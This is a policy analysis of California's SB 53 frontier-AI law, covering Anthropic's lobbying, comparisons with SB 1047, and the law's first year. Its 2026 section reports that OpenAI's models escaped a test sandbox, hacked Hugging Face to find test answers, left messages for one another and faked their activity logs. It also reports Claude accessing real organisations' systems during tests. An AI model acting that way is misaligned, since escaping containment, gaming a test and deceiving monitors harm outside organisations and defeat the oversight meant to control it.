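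Testimony at the committee's hearing on 11 September suggests that the governor's office influenced the final amendments. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, says the final round resulted from negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener had good reason to accept changes the governor's staff insisted on.

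The text offers some support for this. The floor amendments of 5 September moved incident reports from the separately elected Attorney General to OES, and the job of reviewing the definitions to the Department of Technology. Both agencies answer to the governor. Cost is another possible explanation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the Attorney General's department expected to spend about $2 million a year on the bill and said it could not absorb the cost. But the amendments came after the committee responsible for spending had finished with the bill, which fits the governor's involvement somewhat better.

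The best evidence of industry influence is a letter from the Chamber and other trade associations about Wiener's July expansion. They objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", and neither is in the final definition of catastrophic risk. The final bill also met their requests not to give the Attorney General power over the definitions, to reduce the number of overlapping terms, and to let developers use existing model cards. It did not include the 60 days they wanted for correcting violations, and it dropped the 30 days that the July text had allowed for some first violations.

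The final law went further than the letter by removing protection for contractors entirely. The associations did not want the bill to define contractors as employees, but they suggested protecting both groups under a different term. Somebody else may have asked for the full removal, or the associations may have asked for more in private. Their letter also cannot explain the removal of the audits or the lower maximum penalty, because the text they were criticising contained no audits and left the penalties blank. They would not have wanted a higher revenue threshold either, since they objected to judging risk by a company's size.

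Transformer reported that most of the lobbying took place privately in Wiener's office. One exception was OpenAI, which on 11 August asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets OES designate federal rules for developers to follow instead, but only if those rules are at least as strict as California's. This might be a concession to OpenAI, or it might reflect the general wish for federal standards that Wiener and Anthropic also expressed.

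Anthropic's role is especially hard to judge. "Technical assistance" could mean explaining how developers measure computing power, or it could mean proposing amendments that weakened the bill. No known public document lists its requests for SB 53 the way its July 2024 letter listed earlier ones. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments, which is consistent with having negotiated them or having waited for a settled text. The increase in the revenue threshold is weak evidence that Anthropic did not direct the cuts, because it moved the bill away from a figure Anthropic had mentioned publicly and did not reduce Anthropic's own duties.

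Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits, raising the threshold, requiring harm before a theft of weights becomes reportable, dropping contractors or lowering the maximum penalty, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic, TechNet, the governor's office or anyone else was behind any of these cuts. At the hearing on 11 September, Anthropic's representative registered support. Despite the cuts, two trade associations, the Chamber and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Assembly passed it the next day, 57–7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September, 29–8.

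## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 compared with its 2024 requests

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, just under a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In between, it published several statements on how governments should regulate frontier models. It asked for mandatory safety plans in all of them, but gradually stopped asking for liability or any other legal incentive to make those plans good.

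### After the veto

The first of these statements, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from late 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months, by about spring 2026, because models were improving quickly. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the scores it cited rose from 2 percent in October 2023 to 49 percent a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, they rose from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, close to the 81 percent that human experts score. Anthropic thought that models still gave people who wanted to build weapons only a little more help than existing software and the internet did, but that the gap was growing fast.

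Anthropic called policies like its RSP a prototype for regulation. It repeated the three elements in Amodei's August letter (transparency, incentives and few unnecessary burdens) and his warning that transparency alone was not enough. It also wanted a way to verify what companies published.

Its account of the incentives had changed, however, and no longer mentioned liability by name. Instead, Anthropic suggested that regulators could list the threats a company's plan must address and leave the details to the company, or could set standards for the plans to meet. The first option was close to SB 1047's approach, although in July Anthropic had opposed any state control over a plan's contents. Anthropic said it was unsure which mechanism was best and would accept any flexible one that enough people could support.

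Anthropic also rejected Newsom's argument that the rules should take account of how people use a model, though it did not name him. It wrote that regulating the underlying model makes more sense because people can use a product like Claude for almost anything, and that the model is easier to track because training it takes so much money and hardware.

By March 2025, Anthropic was asking only for transparency. In its response to the draft report from Newsom's working group, it pointed out that no law required a frontier company to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice". It wanted light-touch rules that would make companies describe their policies and tests, but didn't say what would make a policy adequate. In the same statement, it said powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026.

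### The federal moratorium

That spring, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's tax and spending package. Amodei opposed this in a New York Times article in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He sympathised with the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but objected that the moratorium would block state legislation without creating a federal plan. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that nobody could predict its effects in ten.

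CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes his alternative, in which states would pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way once Congress set a national standard. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept preemption, as long as a federal law replaced the state ones. It took the same position after the Senate dropped the moratorium. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the White House's July 2025 AI strategy, Anthropic said it would prefer a single national standard but would keep opposing attempts to block state laws if the federal government failed to act.

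### The July 2025 proposal

Anthropic published its own outline of a transparency law, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on 7 July, two days before Wiener expanded SB 53. Under the proposal, the largest developers would publish a "secure development framework", a plan like the RSP, and certify that they were following it. They would also publish a system card for each model, summarising its tests and their results. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, so employees who reported such lies could rely on existing whistleblower law.

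The framework would have to cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harm from models acting on their own in ways their developers did not intend. It would not have to cover cyberattacks by people using a model, although in August 2024 Amodei had named cyberattacks as one of the main dangers.

Anthropic described all this as an interim step while governments, companies and academics worked out agreed safety standards, which might take "months to years". It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. The leading companies already published such plans voluntarily, but Anthropic argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing these disclosures later, when the models were more powerful.

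Given the dates, Wiener may have taken his expansion from Anthropic, but both could have drawn on the working group's final report, which had come out three weeks earlier. Unlike Anthropic's core requirements, Wiener's version also required incident reports and protected employees who reported dangers that didn't involve breaking the law.

### The reasons for the endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after legislators finished narrowing it. It said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", such as its own RSP and system cards. It also feared that, without a law, competition would give companies a growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. Anthropic said SB 53 would prevent this by creating a "level playing field". Senator Scott Wiener's office had used the same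 phrase in July to describe turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

If the companies already do what the bill requires, most of its value lies in preventing them from stopping. SB 53 does this for disclosure, but it does much less to keep safety measures in place. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and a competitor starts releasing models faster because it skips such tests. The developer can remove the promise, publish the new framework within 30 days, explain that its competitors don't do this testing, and still comply. Its customers, employees and critics would know about the change, but Amodei had written a year earlier that public disapproval was only a very soft incentive.

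Anthropic also sent legislators a support letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes at length. Most of the wording matches the public endorsement, including the preference for federal law and the remark that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The public endorsement ended with three improvements Anthropic wanted: attention to powerful models that the computing threshold might miss, more detail about companies' tests, and authority for regulators to update the rules. None of these appears in the quoted parts of the letter, where Anthropic wrote instead that no major bill is perfect, "nor do we expect it to be".

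There was a practical reason to leave them out. The committee heard the bill on 11 September and both houses had voted by the 13th, so asking for more amendments could have endangered it. Still, only legislators could have made the improvements.

Anthropic's claim that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047 was harsher than its 2024 statements about the bill. Amodei had told Newsom that the amended version let each company decide the details of its safety and security protocol, and in late 2024 Anthropic said it had been "positive about it overall". The requirement that developers be able to fully shut down a model might count as a technical mandate, but Amodei had not listed it among his concerns. The phrase may have been useful because Newsom was about to consider SB 53, a second bill from the same senator, and would need a reason to treat it differently. Jack Clark repeated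 the phrase when Newsom signed SB 53, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### SB 53 against the July 2024 list

The table compares SB 53 with the amendments that Anthropic requested to SB 1047 and with its own proposal a year later.

| Subject | July 2024 request | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Company decides the contents | Company decides, but must cover certain weapons and misaligned autonomy | Company decides, but must cover ten topics |
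| Publication | Redacted plan, with a copy kept for five years | Redacted plan and system cards | Redacted plan and transparency reports, with redacted material kept for five years |
| Grounds for state action before harm | Missing or ignored plan, false statements, imminent catastrophic risk | False statements about compliance | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, ignored plan |
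| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan counts in judging reasonable care | Not included | No new rule |
| New regulator | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days | Not included | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Who can blow the whistle | Employees | Whoever existing law protects | Employees in safety roles |
| What they can report | False statements or an ignored plan | False statements about compliance | Any breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger |
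| Coverage thresholds | GovOps may only raise them | Periodic review | Department of Technology recommends changes in either direction |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | None | None | None |
| Government operations | Excludes US military and intelligence work | Not included | Excludes all lawful federal activity |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Allowed | Not included | Allowed, because it does not count as deployment |

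In August 2024, California legislators turned down five requests from Anthropic on SB 1047: limits on court orders, a 15-day reporting deadline, no checks on cloud customers, a narrower definition of critical harm, and narrower grounds for whistleblowing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) meets the first four. It gives the Attorney General no new power to seek injunctions, and its exclusion for federal activity is broader than the one Anthropic requested.

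Anthropic got only part of what it wanted on whistleblowers. SB 53 excludes contractors from whistleblower protection, as Anthropic had requested, but it protects employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no promise. It would therefore protect the engineer in the earlier example, who worried about a danger that her employer's plan never mentioned, as long as her job included assessing or managing such risks.

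SB 53 is weaker in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which would have let the state act against an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. SB 53 requires developers to report imminent dangers to life within 24 hours, but officials would have to rely on their existing emergency powers to respond.

### The missing liability

The most important difference is that SB 53 has no liability rule. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Anthropic had called liability the core of its July 2024 proposal.

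SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the victims of a disaster can still sue. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

In the earlier example of a $20 billion company, Anthropic's negligence rule made a $300 million safety measure worth buying. SB 53's penalties give the company almost no reason to buy it. The company can leave the measure out of its framework and skip it without paying a penalty. If it promises the measure and breaks that promise, it pays at most $1 million per violation, so it is better off not promising. Ordinary negligence law might still give the company a reason to act, but Anthropic had thought that law needed clarifying.

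SB 53 also lacks insurance rules and private regulators, the other "harder incentives" that Anthropic suggested in August 2024. None of the three improvements Anthropic suggested in its endorsement would have added such an incentive, though more detail about tests would make a weak plan easier to recognise.

The simplest explanation is political realism. Newsom had vetoed a bill that included liability, his working group had not seriously discussed liability, and Anthropic had said it wanted a proposal that a "critical mass of stakeholders" could support. Anthropic also presented disclosure as a way for policymakers to learn whether they needed to do more. On this view, SB 53 was the first of several laws, and Anthropic could ask for stronger incentives later.

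That strategy is reasonable if there is time for several laws, but Anthropic's own statements suggested there might not be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution against people using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So Anthropic was less sure than in 2024 that its models were safe without extra protection, yet it was asking for a weaker law.

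### Thresholds and the power to update rules

In July 2024, Anthropic wanted officials to be able to raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. By September 2025, it was warning instead that some powerful models might fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, though it called that figure "an acceptable starting point."

Anthropic did not explain the change, but advances in AI may be one reason. In its July 2025 comments on chip exports, the company observed that the newest reasoning models also gain ability from the computing power they use while working on a task. A threshold based on training does not count that computing power. Another problem, raised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is that more efficient training may reduce the computation needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

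Anthropic asked that regulators be able to update the rules only days after legislators had taken that power from the Attorney General. That left the Department of Technology to make recommendations, the first of them due by 1 January 2027. No public document shows whether Anthropic had argued unsuccessfully for the Attorney General to keep the power or found it easier to support once it was gone.

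Amodei also wanted adaptable regulation in 2024, but he suggested achieving it through auditors, incentives, or rules that required a safety process without specifying its contents. A year later, Anthropic instead wanted regulators to be able to rewrite the rules.

Anthropic's 2025 request for more detail about tests was less of a reversal. In 2024 it had objected to describing every test precisely before training began, while in 2025 it wanted companies to say more about the tests they had already carried out.

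Anthropic had some part in the exemption for smaller companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He may have been referring to the July 2025 proposal, which gave $100 million as an example. If so, Anthropic suggested an exemption but not necessarily the $500 million figure. Neither figure would have exempted Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October 2025.

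### The other developers and the trade groups

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and no other frontier developer did so before the legislature passed it. OpenAI's August letter to Newsom did not name the bill. Lehane (2025), who wrote the letter, argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that a state could not carry out tests that needed national security expertise and sensitive information. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that critics blame for delaying construction.

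OpenAI's main request was that European or federal commitments count as compliance with California's rules. Lehane noted that the company had already announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice and had committed to federal testing of its models. Under his proposal, OpenAI would probably have complied without doing anything new.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta set up a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI was pleased that it created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune (2025)).

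Sources disagree about whether these two companies publicly opposed the bill beforehand. Government Technology describes them as among its largest and most vocal opponents, while IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* cites a Politico report that neither opposed it publicly. The committee's list of registered positions fits Politico's account better, because Anthropic is the only one of the five companies covered by the full rules to appear on it. But companies can also oppose a bill privately or through their trade associations.

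Five business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill outright, and another four opposed it unless legislators amended it. Three of those four, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, explained their reasons in a joint letter that the committee quotes.

The groups thought sending the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months was unnecessary, and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries. SB 53 limits access to officials who need the information and exempts the summaries from public records requests, though neither measure guarantees that the state's computers are secure. The groups also wanted the bill to say that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. They complained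 that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, although the law lets it amend its report later.

Their argument about whistleblowers was close to Anthropic's position in July 2024. They wrote that California's existing law was clear because it protects people who report illegal acts, whereas employees and companies might disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. By September 2025, Anthropic was listing protection for people who report such dangers as something SB 53 would achieve.

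### Effect on passage and signature

KQED called Anthropic's support "a big win for Wiener", and OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called it "a rare and major win" at a time when large technology groups were lobbying against the bill. The endorsement helped supporters answer claims that the requirements were unworkable, because Anthropic, one of the few companies that would have to meet them, said it already met them.

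But there is little evidence that the endorsement changed the result. By 8 September, the bill had passed the Assembly privacy committee 10–0 and cleared the suspense file. The Assembly passed it four days later by 57–7, a wider margin than the 48–16 vote for SB 1047. Anthropic may have won over a few members, but SB 53 also required much less of developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were not campaigning against it by name.

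Anthropic probably influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 even less. His administration had helped negotiate the final text before the endorsement, and in 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill even though Anthropic had told him that companies like itself could comply. Anthropic's technical assistance to Wiener may have mattered more than its public support.

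## How SB 53 worked in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, three of the companies it covers disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. State officials regarded these disclosures as voluntary because they did not think SB 53 required a report.

### The summer's incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past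 California's AI Law*, the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that the agents had left messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

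OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told California legislators on 10 August that the company had found three cases in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. An outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, and the organisations had names very similar to those in the test instructions. Guru stressed that Claude had not broken out of a closed environment, and said no customer data was affected. Meta also disclosed incidents.

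### Whether SB 53 required a report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told the same hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the CalMatters transcript. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and little financial damage, so none of these three applied.

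The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the ...". The deception must happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) applied these conditions and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. It pointed out that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

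METR's finding about the faked logs largely removes that doubt, because an agent that falsifies its own log is deceiving whoever monitors it. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI either. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

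Arnold and Llerena thought catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. The incident arguably met it. Cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight are among the dangers SB 53 lists, and John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the incident showed AI could now carry out attacks autonomously from start to finish. But the law covers only harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises that risk a little. A court could reasonably decide either way.

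Snow may therefore have been too confident. He spoke before METR published its findings, and his exchange with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, covered casualties and damage but not deception. OES later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That is true but does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category.

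Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, California might not have learned much. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so their laws would not have required a report either.

### The same incident under SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in 2024 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of four ways. Two of them fit the OpenAI case: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The second applied because the controls that should have kept OpenAI's agents inside the test environment had plainly failed. OpenAI might have contested the first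 by arguing that its agents were still doing what it had asked, which was to pass the test.

SB 1047's condition about risk is close to the one in SB 53, and OpenAI could have disputed it too, but it was easier to meet. The increase in risk did not have to be "material", damage counted as critical from $500 million, and nobody had to prove deception. Serious damage was more likely while hundreds of agents were attacking another company's systems with nobody directing them than if they had stayed in the test. SB 1047 also required a report once the developer had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so OpenAI could not have waited until it was certain. It would probably have had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

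A penalty would have been harder to impose, because SB 1047 penalized developers for breaching their duties, not for incidents as such. The bill banned the use of dangerous models but exempted "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could lawfully have run a hacking test. The Attorney General would have had to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions, such as adequate cybersecurity, and that this failure caused the harm. The harm could have included theft of property, which might cover the stolen test answers.

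Anthropic's and Meta's incidents might have helped OpenAI in court, because reasonable care was judged partly by comparing a developer's safety and security protocol with those of its competitors. OpenAI could have argued that several leading developers had failed to contain their models that summer, though Anthropic could have answered that an open internet connection is a different failure from a breakout.

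SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits from 1 January 2026. The first might not have been finished by July, and GovOps would have had until 2027 to write binding rules for auditors. But an auditor would have had to assess the company's compliance and internal controls in detail, with access to unredacted documents. The outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research was much narrower. It covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the groups agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded.

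### The incident under Anthropic's 2024 proposal

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, but did not ask legislators to narrow the definition of an incident. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* shows that this definition was already in the earlier text of the bill. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report under Anthropic's version too.

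An incident had to increase the risk of a "critical harm", and Anthropic wanted to remove the catch-all from that term's definition. The July text covered models acting on their own only if a person doing the same thing would commit a serious or violent felony, and hacking may not qualify. Without the catch-all, the state might have had to show that the incident increased the risk of an attack on critical infrastructure.

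Anthropic proposed abolishing the Frontier Model Division, which would have received incident reports under the July text, but did not say who should receive them instead. Its letter did not mention outside audits, so they would still have begun in 2028, as the July text provided.

| Question | SB 1047 as passed | SB 1047 with Anthropic's changes | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a report due? | Probably | Probably | Arguably not |
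| By when? | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| To whom? | Attorney General | Not specified | OES |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Penalty over the attack | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, if a breach of duty caused the harm | Only if OpenAI had ignored or lied about its SSP, or a catastrophe was imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, if OpenAI had ignored or lied about its framework |
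| Penalty for failing to report | Only if the failure caused harm or an imminent risk | None, unless a catastrophe was imminent | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 is the strictest of the three on a company that fails to send a required report. It is also the only one under which OpenAI could plausibly argue that it did not have to report because its agents had not deceived it.

The longer deadline would have made little difference for the attack itself, since OpenAI disclosed it publicly within days of Hugging Face's announcement. It might have mattered more for the earlier warning signs. If OpenAI had concluded on 31 May that the irregular activity was a reportable incident, its report would have been due by 3 June under SB 1047 and by 15 June under Anthropic's version. Even the later report could have alerted the state in time, at least a month before Hugging Face announced the breach. The definition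 of an incident therefore mattered more here than the deadline, although the public does not know enough about the activity in May to say whether it would have qualified.

Arnold and Llerena offer a way to settle the dispute over deadlines. If writing a full report would distract people from containing an incident, the company could send a short notice immediately and the details later. They also think incidents like this one may not need to be reported very quickly, which partly supports Anthropic's objection to the 72-hour rule.

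### Wiener's claim

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. The dates support him, since a bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and the reporting duty had no later start date. Penalties and audits would have begun on 1 January 2026. GovOps would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, safety guidance and updated computing thresholds, but the reporting duty did not depend on any of these.

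He is probably also right about the definition, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident increased the risk of a critical harm. But even if SB 1047 had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it. The threat of a large penalty for carelessness might have led OpenAI to secure its test environment better, or the law might only have produced a report to a state office with few technical experts. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an obvious interest in defending his vetoed bill.

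The incident did not change every opponent's mind. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the House Democrats who had written to Newsom against SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought the federal government should do the regulating.

Wiener also continued to defend SB 53, telling KQED in July that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He added that more work remained because AI was still developing quickly.

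### What the first year produced

It is hard to tell how well companies have complied with SB 53. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", but did not name a company or a duty it had neglected. Snow said OES had built a secure portal for reports and had briefed developers on their obligations after the summer's incidents. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the portal, he said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but did not say whether it had received any reports.

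OES should provide more information from 2027, when it must begin sending the California Legislature and governor an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents. The reports will leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and they will contain very little if developers decide that incidents like OpenAI's are not reportable.

The state might also learn about such incidents from the confidential summaries that large developers must send it about the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's test was internal, so a summary could include an assessment of what went wrong. But SB 53 only requires companies to summarize assessments they have made, and sets no standard for how thorough those assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules reward companies for assessing their risks less rigorously or not at all.

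Companies have meanwhile been weakening the plans that SB 53 requires them to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as their models approached certain danger levels, KQED reported. Anthropic had made its promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had presented as a prototype for regulation. Some of these changes may have come before SB 53 took effect, but the law still allowed such changes in 2026 if companies published and explained them. SB 53 therefore did not guarantee the protection against competitive pressure that Anthropic had expected.

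However, the companies' own plans still appear to influence what they do. In August, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report reaching the threshold, though the July 2025 text of the bill would have.

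There are no publicly known penalties under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident, and OpenAI could face a penalty if he finds that it broke its published framework. The maximum penalty would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the investigation might produce information that METR and Redwood agreed not to look for.

Newsom's office defended the law, telling Mission Local it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But only the legislature can make those updates. Snow said OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators on any needed changes.

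### Carnegie's assessment

On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of the law by Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Carnegie's Scott Singer. The study presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence about AI risks that legislators can use in later laws.

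Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 "a critical first step." They want California to develop better ways of evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and may then advance very quickly. They think important choices remain about which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

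The summer's events support the Carnegie group's concern about incident reports. They fit less well with its description of "trust but verify" as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims. California learned about the OpenAI incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it, and outside researchers could study it only on OpenAI's terms.

The study's contributors are well informed but not entirely detached. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, and he joined Anthropic after finishing his work on the study. Another co-author now works at OES, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

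### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would address how the Hugging Face attack happened, whereas a wider reporting duty would mainly mean that the state learned about it afterwards.

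Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused great cost and delay. But SB 53's full requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the new rules would burden start-ups only if legislators extended them further. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

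Anthropic's public comments on changing the law were more tentative. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked how legislators should deal with cyberattacks that are serious but too small to meet SB 53's definitions. Guru responded by asking whether the law should cover less powerful models, since one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. She said Anthropic wanted to work with legislators on this, but that she worked on the technical side and did not know all of its policy initiatives.

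Lowering the computing threshold would clearly depart from Anthropic's July 2024 position that officials should only be able to raise it. But it would not have made the OpenAI incident reportable, because OpenAI's models were already powerful enough for SB 53 to apply. Guru mainly discussed which models the law should cover, although Bauer-Kahan had asked which kinds of incident it covers. Guru's other suggestions included safety testing before the release of capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

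### The new auditing laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires GovOps to certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the expertise to test AI models and assess their risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), this made California the third state with an official framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia.

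These laws address the shortage of qualified auditors that the Assembly privacy committee identified in 2025. They do not restore the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53, so a developer can still comply with that law without hiring an auditor. If legislators later require audits, the state should have a list of people able to do them.

That will take time, because GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to set up the certification scheme. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. This is about right for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026, but the gap between the two bills was only one year for incident reports.

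The METR investigation shows why independence is difficult to guarantee. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Lindsay described billions of agent actions to review, so METR may have had no practical alternative. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its tools, its access and the scope of its questions can miss problems even if it is honest.

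Anthropic has made no known public statement for or against SB 813 or AB 1405, and its earlier comments could support either position. In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei worried that SB 1047's ambiguous audit provisions could lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, or to audits that neglected the bill's core safety aims. But he also wrote that, if implemented well, the same arrangement could produce "well-defined standards for auditors and a well-functioning audit ecosystem".

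## The laws Anthropic backed or drafted after SB 53

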